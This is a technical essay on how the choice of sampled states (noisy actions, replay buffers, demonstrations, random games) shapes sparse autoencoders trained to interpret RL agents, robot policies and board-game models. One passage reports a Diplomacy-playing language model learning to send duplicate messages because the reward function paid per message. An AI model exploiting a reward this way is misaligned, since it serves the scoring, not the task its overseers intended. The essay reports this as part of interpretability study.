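Suppose an agent has four possible actions, and a state lies three specific wrong moves off the agent's usual path. The agent corrects any single error, so the three wrong moves must come in a row. If the sequence can begin at any step and each wrong move has probability q, the expected number of visits in 10 million steps is 10,000,000 × q³.

| Action rule | Probability of each wrong move | Visits in 10 million steps |
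|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon 0.05 | 1.25% | about 20 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 2% | about 80 |
| Epsilon 0.2 | 5% | about 1,250 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 10.1% | about 10,400 |

Adding a little noise at each step takes the agent to more states near its usual path, but seldom to states that take several errors in a row to reach. In 10 million steps at epsilon 0.05, the agent makes a particular error about 125,000 times, a particular pair of errors in a row about 1,600 times and a particular sequence of three about 20 times. With so few examples, a latent for a feature of the state after those three errors would barely lower the SAE's loss.

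These are high estimates. If the sequence can start at only one step in a hundred, they all fall by a factor of 100, and epsilon 0.05 will probably never reach the state. A sampled policy may also give the three moves very different probabilities. If two each have a probability of 2% and the third has 0.01% because the agent predicts a disastrous outcome, the expected number of visits falls from 80 to 0.4. Epsilon-random exploration would still make that third move as often as any other.

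Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, give the probability of a particular sequence of k random actions as (ε/|A|)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions. They simulated an open grid in which the greedy policy moved straight down from the top centre. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around that route. Even when every move was random, it took a long time to reach the bottom corners.

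With sticky actions instead, the agent in this example reaches the state after about one attempted turn in 64 if all three wrong moves continue in its previous direction. If any of them needs an action the agent has not just taken, sticky actions alone never produce the sequence.

### Random bursts and random starts

Grouping the random moves together makes deep errors much more common. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions start a burst of three uniformly random moves. About 3% of all moves are then random, which is less than at epsilon 0.05, but the agent reaches the state about 1,500 times in 10 million steps, compared with 20 at epsilon 0.05. This happens because each burst has a 1 in 64 chance of being the right sequence, and the agent cannot correct its course until the burst ends.

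In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used longer bursts of random actions to test agents that played Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Each agent played normally for between 100 and 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed control. The same schedule could supply states for an SAE. The researcher would need to label each frame as before, during or after the burst, because the frames after it show how the agent responds to its new situation. If the game ends during the burst, there are no such frames.

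Witty and colleagues found that, after these interventions, their agents consistently overestimated future reward in states that the agents' own play would not reach. An SAE trained on such states would learn how the network represents them, including its mistakes. Its latents would capture something real about the network, but they might not help explain its ordinary play.

Bursts can also repeat one random action. Dabney and colleagues choose an action at random and repeat it n times, with a probability proportional to 1/n². Most bursts are short, but about 24% last at least three moves. Epsilon is now the probability of starting a burst. If it is 0.05 and the three wrong moves in the example are all the same, a long enough burst of that move starts at about one decision in 330, compared with one in 512,000 for ordinary epsilon-random exploration. If the sequence is left, up, left, the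 agent completes it a little over a third as often as with ordinary exploration, because repeating a move can break the sequence.

Dabney and colleagues note other weaknesses: the agent can push against a wall for thousands of steps or die early in a long burst. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a fixed distribution of burst lengths was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving a lot of physical contact. It worked better to choose the length based on how unfamiliar the current state was. Those experiments measured how well agents learned, so they give only indirect guidance on collecting states from an agent that has finished training.

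A separate exploring agent can search more deliberately. In *GameBoyWorlds*, this agent plays a second round in which it earns rewards only for screens that the first round missed. The game can produce all the screens it collects, but how often each one appears depends on the agent's search, so features common in ordinary play may become rare in the data.

Random starts are simpler. The agent waits a random number of steps, from zero to k, and then plays normally. In a deterministic game, a greedy agent can then produce up to k + 1 different trajectories. This may not help much. Machado and colleagues, for example, found that waiting had no effect in Freeway. Starting with random moves gives more variety. Witty and colleagues trained one Amidar agent with 50 random moves at the start of each game, and it earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when it took over from a human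 player. An agent trained this way would already have encountered random starts in training. Researchers can also place an agent directly in a constructed state.

Varied starts and noisy actions don't change the environment itself. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of mazes and found that random starts and sticky actions did not necessarily reveal whether an agent had memorized them. SAE data could have the same weakness. If every recording comes from the same few mazes, a latent for a particular maze may look like a latent for a general feature of its layout, and researchers could tell the two apart only by testing on new mazes.

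### What the Ms. Pac-Man studies did

In two studies, DuPlessie collected the SAE data with sticky actions but no epsilon-random exploration. The agents first trained for 20,000 games, with epsilon falling steadily from 20% to 5% over the first half and staying at 5% after that. The environment also repeated the previous action 25% of the time. Because the program checked for a repeat first, random moves replaced 15% of the agent's decisions at the start of training and 3.75% in the second half.

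For the 20,000 later games that supplied the SAE data, DuPlessie set epsilon to zero and kept sticky actions at 25%. DuPlessie explains that the agent was no longer learning, so it had nothing to gain from exploration, and that sticky actions varied the games more subtly, which gave the SAE diverse states that still resembled the agent's normal play.

The second reason is sound if the aim is to explain the agents' normal play, which included sticky actions. The first does not account for the SAE, which was still learning and could have benefited from states that the agent rarely reached. The agents could play well from some of those states. DuPlessie found that they often did so after having no control for the first ten seconds of a game, although they made errors slightly more often in unusual situations.

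The first study trained one agent and one SAE. About 80% of the latents were dead over 1,000 games, though DuPlessie thinks the true share is probably somewhat lower. One live latent, number 1410, was active on 2.39% of frames, when the player was losing its last life. The agent's moves have no effect at that point, so the feature is useless for scoring. The SAE can still learn it because the player loses its last life in almost every game.

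The second study, in which 70% to 85% of latents were dead, repeated the procedure with 24 agents whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live latents, and a curve based on that number accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live latents may reflect how many features the task requires.

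Each SAE learned from its own agent's games, and a weak agent probably sees different parts of the maze from a strong one. The number of live latents could therefore depend on the states the agent visited as well as on its network. Running all 24 networks on one shared set of frames, then training new SAEs, would help separate the two.

### Other causes of dead latents

DuPlessie did not try another sampling rule, so these studies cannot show that the rule caused the dead latents. The activations may have caused them instead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares SAEs trained with identical settings on several networks. Almost no latents were dead for the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

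They traced much of the difference to the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ contains the standard deviation of each neuron. When γ is large, the activations form a tight group far from zero. At the start of training, a latent pointing away from that group is negative on every input, so it never activates. In a TopK SAE, many other latents are positive but never rank among the k largest. The share of dead latents at the start is approximately

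Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m) − C/γ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the number of latents, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. With DuPlessie's settings of k = 50 and m = 2,048, this gives about 71% at γ = 3 and 82% at γ = 4. The similarity to the Ms. Pac-Man results may be a coincidence, since DuPlessie counted dead latents after training and the value of γ for those agents is unknown. But their activations had passed through a ReLU, so none was negative and the average could easily have been far from zero.

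DuPlessie's SAEs subtracted a learned bias from the activations, which can gradually remove their average during training. Simon and colleagues found that this happens very slowly when γ is large, and that 75% to 90% of latents could still be dead after 2 million training steps. Subtracting the average before training reduced the initial share of dead latents for AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

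Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found a similar effect in game-playing agents. The agents' early layers had fixed random weights, and the next layer had 64 units. In Pong, subtracting the average screen increased the number of live units in that layer from 3–6 to 59–63, although the game and the early layers were the same. Norton withdrew an earlier conclusion that the number of live units measures a game's complexity.

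The sampling rule might still matter through γ. Repetitive play could reduce the spread of the activations without moving their average much closer to zero, which would raise γ and leave more latents dead. To test whether a sampling rule reveals more features, a researcher should calculate γ for each set of recordings and subtract that set's average activation before training. Otherwise, one rule might produce more live latents just because its activations are easier for the SAE to train on.

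### An agent's habits

An agent's habits can also affect the data when the environment is random. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules assigns each of four shapes to a bucket, and the agent has to work out which rule applies from whether the game accepts its moves. The agent learned first from example games and then from rewards, using A2C.

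This agent chooses an object's column, then its row, then a bucket. Each choice is an input to the next, so it affects later activations, unlike in a memoryless DQN. The study looked for latents that were at least 80% precise for a particular shape or bucket, meaning that the agent chose that shape or bucket in at least 80% of the decisions where the latent was active. At least one of these latents was active in an average of 78.5% of the decisions for each shape and in all the decisions for each bucket.

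Coverage also differed between shapes, although the rules treat them alike. The paper suggests that the agent may prefer to clear one shape before another. If it clears circles first, the circle decisions come mostly from full boards, before it has had much feedback, and the triangle decisions come from emptier boards, when it already knows the rule. The SAE could then learn latents for these combinations of shape and stage of play instead of for the shapes themselves. The study did not test this explanation, but a future experiment could do so by choosing each object at random and letting the agent choose only the bucket.

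The agent also often begins with a move that fits the second rule, then switches to the first rule if the game rejects that move. If it always began this way, the recordings would contain switches from the second rule to the first but none from the first to the second. Replacing 5% of its opening buckets with random ones would make the first move fit the first rule in only about 1% of games. The researcher could instead choose the opening move in half the games and let the agent play the rest.

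## Using recorded data: replay buffers and demonstrations

Replay buffers and demonstrations contain states that the finished agent did not choose. Random moves take the agent a few steps off its usual path, but recorded data can include states it would need dozens of unlikely moves to reach.

### Running old states through the final network

Stored observations have to be run through the final network, even if the training program saved activations or memory states with them. A direction that represented "ghost nearby" halfway through training may represent something else by the end, so an SAE trained on old and new activations together would describe a mixture of several networks.

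The inputs also have to match what the agent receives in use. If the training program rescales observations using running averages, the researcher should apply the final averages to the old data. Buffers often store single frames to save space, even when the network takes several at once. The researcher then has to recombine the frames in order, without joining the end of one game to the start of the next. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program whose network takes the current board and the seven before it. A single position without those earlier boards is not a normal input for that network.

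A recurrent agent carries a memory vector from step to step. To rebuild it, the researcher runs the final network through every stored observation from the start of the episode. If the buffer holds only fragments, the researcher can discard the activations from the first part of each fragment, where the network is still building up its memory. To find out how much to discard, the researcher can start the network partway through a few complete episodes with an empty memory and count the steps until its activations match those from the full run.

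When a transformer agent runs on recorded data, the earlier steps in its context window include another player's actions, so the final network processes a history it would not have produced. A similar problem occurs within a single step for some robot policies, which generate an action as a series of tokens, each conditioned on the earlier ones. If a demonstrator closed the gripper where the agent would have kept it open, feeding in the demonstrator's action tokens produces activations for a choice the agent would not make. Letting the agent generate its own action avoids this.

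The way a program samples from its buffer can also distort the data. Under prioritised replay, the training program draws a transition more often if the agent's prediction of future reward was far off. If the researcher reuses that sampler, transition i enters the SAE's data with probability Pᵢ instead of 1/N, where N is the number of stored transitions. The researcher can avoid this by drawing uniformly, or correct for it by multiplying each sample's loss by 1/(N·Pᵢ), so that a transition drawn five times too often counts one-fifth as much. The priorities don't reliably show which transitions the finished agent predicts poorly, since many of them date from earlier versions of the agent.

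### A mixture of past policies

If vⱼ is the visitation distribution of version j of the agent, including its exploration noise, and wⱼ is the share of stored steps that came from that version, the buffer's state frequencies are

v(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(s)

The SAE's loss on the buffer is the same weighted average of its losses on each version's states.

Suppose the agent's training in the grid had ten equal stages. The agent spent 10% of its steps in the mud during the first stage, 2% during the second and none after that, so the mud makes up 1.2% of states in a complete log of training. With λ = 0.1 and a feature of strength 1, a latent for the mud lowers the loss by about 0.011 on this log and by zero on the finished agent's own play. "Outside the mud" is also no longer true in every state, so the bias cannot reconstruct it perfectly.

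A typical buffer, however, has a fixed capacity, and new transitions overwrite the oldest ones. If it holds only the last tenth of training, the mud is no longer in it by the end. It then contains the play of a nearly finished agent with some exploration noise, which the researcher could have collected directly. To keep the early mistakes, someone has to save the full log, or copies of the buffer, during training.

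Agents trained with PPO or A2C normally have no replay buffer, because these methods discard their data after each update. Saved copies of the network from different points in training can generate the data instead. The researcher runs each copy in the environment, passes the resulting states through the final network and sets the weights wⱼ directly. This also works for agents that have a buffer, and it avoids the buffer's own weights.

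Including early states gives later ones less weight. If the agent reached a certain level of a game only in the last of the ten stages, and spent 5% of that stage's steps there, the level makes up 0.5% of the complete log. A latent for a feature of that level then reduces the average loss a tenth as much as it would in data from the last stage alone. Early versions of the agent also tend to lose quickly, so a complete log may contain many opening positions.

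For a memoryless network, old data can separate two features only by adding states, since the old actions don't affect the activations. For example, the final greedy network might prepare to move up in the mud, so "about to move up" would occur outside the left column. But "in the left column" would still occur only alongside "about to move up", so absorption would lower the loss.

Thousands of later updates may also have overwritten what the network learned from its early mistakes. If so, the SAE will capture the degraded response that remains.

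### Behaviour that changes during training

These points about buffers follow from the loss, and there appear to be no experiments that train an SAE on an agent's replay buffer. The nearest study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used text logs from training the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Two training runs of 25 batches each produced 6,400 game records.

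They passed the text of these records through a different language model, Gemma, and used an existing SAE instead of training one on the records. That SAE has about 262,000 latents and was trained on Gemma's activations on other data. For most of the analysis, they took 900 records from the more successful run and calculated how each latent's activity on the agent's own words changed over training.

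Several latents for imperial role-play, including references to Napoleon and royal titles, became more active during training, and some rose sharply at batch 13. Another latent responded to duplicate messages, which the reward function encouraged by giving 0.02 points per message. While checking this latent, the team noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. Recordings of the finished agent would probably have contained both habits, but they would not have included the earlier play that shows the habits were new.

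The logs also helped explain why the other run stopped improving. Rewards in the two runs were similar until batch 9, but one latent began to diverge between them at batch 6. It responded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, which only the successful agent learned to use.

The study shows that logs from across training contain variation that a recording of the final policy lacks. Because the dictionary was fixed in advance, the study cannot show whether an SAE trained on those logs would have learned different latents from one trained on late play. The latents also reflect how Gemma processes the text, and Qwen3 may represent the same behaviour differently.

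Rare behaviour remained hard to check. Yan and colleagues asked 32 people to judge which of two passages came from later in training. They made these judgements with and without a description based on either the latents or a language model's summaries. A description of how the agent divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. One about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, and several of the passages in that test contained no foreign language.

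### What demonstrations leave out

The effect of using demonstrations depends on how the agent learned. An agent trained only by reward has not trained on human play. Many robot policies, however, are trained to imitate demonstrations, and an SAE trained on the same recordings gets the network's activations only on inputs the network was trained on.

A small error can take an imitator into a state no expert visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem of *compounding error* in 2011. Ahmed and colleagues cite it as a reason that robot policies can fail even under conditions like those in their training.

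Suppose a task takes 160 steps and the imitator errs with probability ε = 0.01 at each step while it is in states that experts visit. In the worst case, it never returns to such states after an error. The expected number of steps before or at the first error is

(1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 80

so the other 80 steps, half of the task, take place in states that the demonstrations don't contain. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is still about 12 steps. Real agents recover from many errors, which makes these numbers upper limits for the given error rates.

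A feature such as "the object has slipped out of the gripper" may therefore be common in the agent's own failures but almost absent from expert data, where a latent for it would barely lower the loss. Adding failed demonstrations only partly helps, because a human operator's mistakes may not resemble the agent's.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to let the imitator act, ask the expert what to do in the states the imitator reached, and add the answers to the training data. An SAE doesn't need an expert's answers, so the researcher can simply let the agent act and record its activations.

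### Robot policies on stored demonstrations

Most of the evidence about demonstrations comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They ran stored episodes through the models without letting the robot act. For π0.5, they used 1,693 episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 2,000 episodes, including 250 failures, from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings from many places. A caption on their project page describes the activations as coming from rollouts, but the paper specifies the stored datasets.

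They then asked whether each latent was *general*, meaning that it responded to similar events in many episodes, or *memorised*, meaning that it belonged to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They used four measures:

- onset count, o: how many separate times the latent switches on in an episode;
- episode coverage, c: the share of episodes in which it is active;
- activation magnitude, a: how strongly it responds on average;
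- relative run length, ℓ: how much of an episode one continuous activation lasts.

A classifier learned to combine the measures from 30 latents that the team had labelled by hand. For LIBERO, its formula for the log-odds that a latent is general was

−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ

This classifier labelled 188 of the 7,175 live latents (2.6%) from four layers of π0.5's vision-language backbone as general on LIBERO. It labelled 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) as general on DROID, and 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) for OpenVLA. The original abstract therefore stated that the large majority of latents corresponded to memorised sequences from specific demonstrations.

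Latents classed as "memorised" can still have a general meaning. The formula favours latents that activate repeatedly. A latent that activates exactly once in every episode starts with log-odds of −0.51, so it counts as general only if its average activation is about 1 or more. A latent for task completion might well activate this way. Swann and colleagues found one that was active in over 99% of episodes, and the classifier gave it only a 58% chance of being general. They also note that some latents with a general meaning were classed as memorised because the relevant situation was rare in the data.

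Most of the memorised latents' activity also cannot come from single episodes. The SAE kept 100 latents active on each frame, so the average latent was active on about 5% of LIBERO frames, and one episode supplies only about 0.06% of them. LIBERO has only about 20 distinct visual environments, and many latents may identify one of them. Still, the team found a clear meaning for 95 of 120 latents sampled at random from both models.

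It is harder to tell whether the memorisation came from the robot's network or from the recordings. DROID gave more general latents than LIBERO, but Swann and colleagues used a differently fine-tuned version of π0.5 and a different classifier for each. They also compared several versions of π0.5 on DROID. The median probability that a latent was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, a method that protects the network's earlier abilities. These differences suggest that the network contributes to the memorisation, but they are small enough that random variation between SAEs might explain them.

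The OpenVLA figure is also hard to interpret because the paper names a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial tasks but takes the activations from LIBERO's Goal tasks, which it describes as matching the fine-tuning data. If both details are right, OpenVLA was processing demonstrations of tasks it had not been fine-tuned on.

Some general latents clearly affected behaviour. When the researchers added the direction of a latent for lining up the gripper above an object, the simulated robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Adding the direction of a latent for carrying an object made it skip the grasp and move straight to the goal. Other latents with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

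The abstract of a revised version omits the statement that most latents are memorised and adds experiments on physical robots, in which amplifying general latents had the expected effects and removing them ruined performance. The project page of Swann and colleagues also omits the statement from its abstract but keeps the original percentages in a table, so the omission is not evidence that the percentages were wrong.

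In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) added three measures to the four, including how well a latent's activity predicts the robot's next actions. This lets them separate general latents that reflect the present situation from those that carry information about what comes next, which coverage and onset counts cannot do.

### Robot policies on their own attempts

Ahmed and colleagues recorded vision-language-action models performing tasks, and trained SAEs on both successful and failed attempts. π0.5 rarely failed in the LIBERO simulator, so the researchers moved and rotated the objects until 30% of its attempts failed.

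They also named latents differently. They fixed a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", before looking at any activations. A latent received a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the latent was active, and the latent was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. The latent had to be active at least 50 times in these new episodes, across at least five of them, with no more than half of those activations in any one episode.

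In the hardest test, which used OpenVLA, the team trained the SAE and named its features using nine tasks from each set, at 12 of 20 starting arrangements. They then checked the names on the other eight arrangements and on a tenth task. Some names for the robot's situation and some for its upcoming actions remained accurate in both checks. No names remained accurate for individual neurons, random directions or the dictionary from an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

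For π0.5, the test used new arrangements of tasks from the SAE's training data. In each task, 42 to 53 concepts had at least one latent whose name still fit, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates of the activation vector and 8 to 11 for random directions. The results for OpenVLA were also fairly stable, as two SAEs with different random initializations shared 81% to 83% of their named latents.

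A closed-loop test supported many of the names. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, holding one OpenVLA latent at a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random directions of the same size raised it by at most 8 percentage points. In π0.5, the latents moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the latent for +x movement lowered the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. A latent can therefore predict an action reliably in recorded data without making the agent more likely to take it.

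### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in nearly every other respect besides the source of their data, so their results are not enough to conclude that demonstrations produce memorised latents and an agent's own attempts produce general ones.

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Stored demonstrations | The agent's successes and failures |
| Input to the SAE | Average of all tokens in a frame | Each token separately |
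| Latents per activation dimension | 1 (0.5 for OpenVLA) | 4 |
| Sparsity | TopK, 100 active | Penalty, about 30 to 125 active |
| Test of a latent | Classifier based on four measures | Fixed concepts, checked on new episodes |
| Main result | Share of latents that are general | Number of concepts with a valid latent |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the averaging and the naming method, and the loss gives good reason to suspect the averaging. A frame gives π0.5 about 768 image tokens. Suppose a feature of strength a appears on 20 of them because it concerns one small object. Averaging reduces its strength to 20a/768, or 0.026a, while a feature of the same strength on every token keeps its full strength. Ignoring the sparsity limit, if both features occur equally often, a latent for the small object reduces the squared error by only 0.07% as much as a latent for the whole-scene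 feature. An SAE trained on averages will therefore favour properties such as the room or the background, which vary from one group of demonstrations to another.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested how much averaging affects behaviour. Replacing a VLA's activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on averages reduced task success from 96% to 8%, while using an SAE trained on separate tokens reduced it only to 94%. Swann and colleagues did try SAEs on less heavily averaged data and found the results promising but generally harder to interpret.

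Dictionary size may have mattered too. Swann and colleagues kept their dictionaries small because larger ones had more dead latents. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that an offset common to all activations made up 88% to 95% of each vector's length. They subtracted the average activation before training, and their larger dictionaries then had no dead latents. This fits Simon and colleagues' finding that a large average activation leaves latents dead.

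The main results also measure different things, and a dictionary could score well on one and badly on the other. When the physical robot placed a pot and lid on a stove, at most 150 of the 8,192 latents for π0.5's backbone (1.8%) kept a concept name on new attempts. In a task with cups, at most 228 (2.8%) did. Both shares are close to the 2.6% of latents that Swann and colleagues classed as general on LIBERO. An unnamed latent isn't necessarily memorised, since it may represent something missing from the list of concepts. A dictionary in which 98% of latents have no tested general meaning can still cover dozens of useful concepts.

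Failed attempts may still have helped, but Ahmed and colleagues did not report an SAE trained on successes alone. Neither study compared an SAE trained on demonstrations with one trained on the agent's own attempts while keeping everything else equal. To isolate the effect of the data source, a researcher could take one version of π0.5, train SAEs of the same design on equal numbers of frames from each source, and apply both tests to the same new episodes.

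### AlphaZero on human games

Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers have passed both human games and the agent's own games through the same network. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The positions they used came from about 100,000 human games, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about an agent from outside data it never learned from.

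*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for what human games might miss by comparing the *rank* of AlphaZero's activations on human games with the rank on its own games. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. The board positions themselves had similar ranks in both sets of games. At layers 19 and 23, the activations had a higher rank on AlphaZero's own games, so they included directions that did not appear in the activations on human games.

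They used the same idea to judge whether an individual concept was new. After finding the main directions in each set of activations, they measured how accurately each set of directions could reconstruct the concept's own direction:

novelty = error with human-game directions − error with AlphaZero-game directions

A positive score means AlphaZero's games represent the concept better. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes teaching four chess grandmasters new concepts from the network.

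The concepts came from convex optimisation, not an SAE, but the result about rank also matters for SAEs. If no activation in the training data has a component along some direction, any component along it in a reconstruction only adds error. Training on human games would therefore not lead an SAE to learn a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games.

Two data sources can have the same rank but contain different features. Suppose each cell on the greedy route in the grid has its own direction, at right angles to the others. The five cells then have rank five. Adding the mud raises the rank to six if the mud also has a separate direction. If its direction is a mixture of the other five, the rank stays at five, even though the greedy data contain no example of the mud. Superposition makes such overlaps likely. Rank also doesn't depend on how often a direction occurs, so a single unusual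 game can raise it without giving an SAE enough examples to learn a latent for that direction.

### New continuations from recorded positions

Recorded data can also provide starting points from which the agent continues playing. Poupart did this with Leela Chess Zero, using about 20,000 games from the archives of TCEC, a competition for chess programs. The games supplied 20 million positions, and Poupart drew 200,000 of them for training. From each position, Poupart used the network's scores to choose an optimal continuation and sampled randomly among its other moves to produce suboptimal ones.

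These continuations include the aftermath of weaker moves, which strong players seldom demonstrate. They also allow a direct comparison, since the good and bad continuations begin from the same position. Poupart's *contrastive* SAE takes the activations for the starting position and a later one together. It divides its latents into a group c for what the two continuations have in common and a group d for what distinguishes them. The loss has an additional term,

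‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + and − mark the optimal and suboptimal continuations and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The left-hand part penalises any difference between the common latents. The right-hand part penalises a distinguishing latent for being active in both continuations.

Some of the resulting latents seemed to concern piece safety or rook threats. Others responded only to one square or a single trajectory, so letting the agent continue from recorded positions did not prevent memorisation. The latents also separated good play from bad only weakly. A simple classifier using all of them was right 58% of the time about whether a position came from an optimal or a suboptimal continuation, compared with 50% for guessing on equal numbers of each. Poupart suggests that the method of choosing the suboptimal moves may have influenced the latents, and leaves measuring that effect to future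 work.

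## Generating states the agent would not reach

Poupart's continuations began from positions that chess programs had reached. A researcher can also make states that no competent player has visited by playing random legal moves from the start, drawing valid states from a simulator or level generator, changing one thing in a recorded state, or feeding the network an arbitrary input such as noise or an impossible board.

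Witty and colleagues call a state reachable if at least one policy has a non-negligible probability of getting there from a normal start. In one of their examples, an agent has to move right at every step, so no policy can take it to the upper left corner of the grid. Unlike an image of random pixels, the corner is still a valid state of the game, and the agent could act sensibly if someone placed it there.

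### Random legal play

Random legal play is epsilon-random exploration with epsilon set to 1 and illegal moves excluded. It breaks correlations that come from a player's habits, but not those that come from the rules. In the board game Othello, for example, every move adds one disc, so the number of discs rises with the move number whichever moves the players choose.

Random play suits Othello because random games last about as long as championship games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives an average of 60.0 moves for random games and 59.8 for championship games. In Ms. Pac-Man, random joystick moves would probably lose the game early and yield mostly opening frames.

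Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from earlier moves, without showing it the board. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On held-out games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to identify the contents of each square. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 9.4% of squares for the championship version and 1.7% for the random-game version.

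In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both models by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The random-game model still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately. The championship model also tended to allow different continuations after two openings that led to the same board.

They found a similar difference in models that gave directions around Manhattan. When random detours replaced 10% of the directions, a model trained on random walks produced valid routes 100% of the time, while a model trained on shortest paths did so 8% of the time. The random-walk model was also about 17 times as large and was trained on about 31 times as many sequences. In Othello, the model trained on random games had almost 180 times as many games as the model it was compared with. The variety of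 the data may explain much of the difference in both cases, but neither comparison separates the effect of variety from the effect of having more data.

Random games are ordinary data for the Othello model trained on them, but off-distribution for the model trained on championship games. An SAE trained on the championship model's activations from random games would learn partly from activations that lead to illegal predictions. That could help explain the model's failures, but it might be of little use for understanding how the model handles championship positions. Li et al. and Vafa et al. varied only the models' training data, and neither study trained an SAE.

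Random play also finds failures only by chance. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead uses an adversary to search for valid chess sequences that make a model break the rules. States found this way could help test a dictionary, but as training data they would greatly overstate how often the model fails.

### Scoring a dictionary against a known board

Board games let researchers check a dictionary against a list of known properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two models. One was the random-game Othello model. The other had the same architecture but was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess to predict chess moves. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and were trained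 on activations taken after the sixth layer for 300 million tokens.

*Coverage* measures how well single latents match the listed properties. A latent counts as on when its activity exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its match with a property is the F₁ score,

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is how often the property is true when the latent is on, and recall is how often the latent is on when the property is true. Coverage takes the best latent's score for each property and averages these scores over all the properties.

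*Board reconstruction* tests the latents together. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every property that each latent indicated with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was true whenever one of its latents was on, then calculated the F₁ score for the whole board.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
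|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because many latents respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. If such a latent is active only when the pawn is on e4, but in just 20% of those positions, its F₁ score for the pawn is 0.33. The latent still helps reconstruct the board. The pawn and knight often appear together in human openings, so this latent may result from the merging described earlier. Random chess games would produce the pair less often and might lead an SAE to separate the two pieces, but this study did not test that.

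The Othello coverage score is probably too low. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the scoring program divides by 192 properties although only 128 can count toward the score, which limits coverage to 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same calculation, the corrected score is 0.78.

Correlations in the games can also inflate a score. Chess pieces on their starting squares indicate roughly how far a game has progressed, so Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the score. Including them raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

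Karvonen and colleagues varied the training method, size and sparsity of their chess and Othello SAEs, but did not vary the source of the games within either game. The chess SAEs learned from a model of human play and the Othello SAEs from a model of random play, but chess and Othello differ in too many other ways for a comparison of the scores to isolate the effect of the data.

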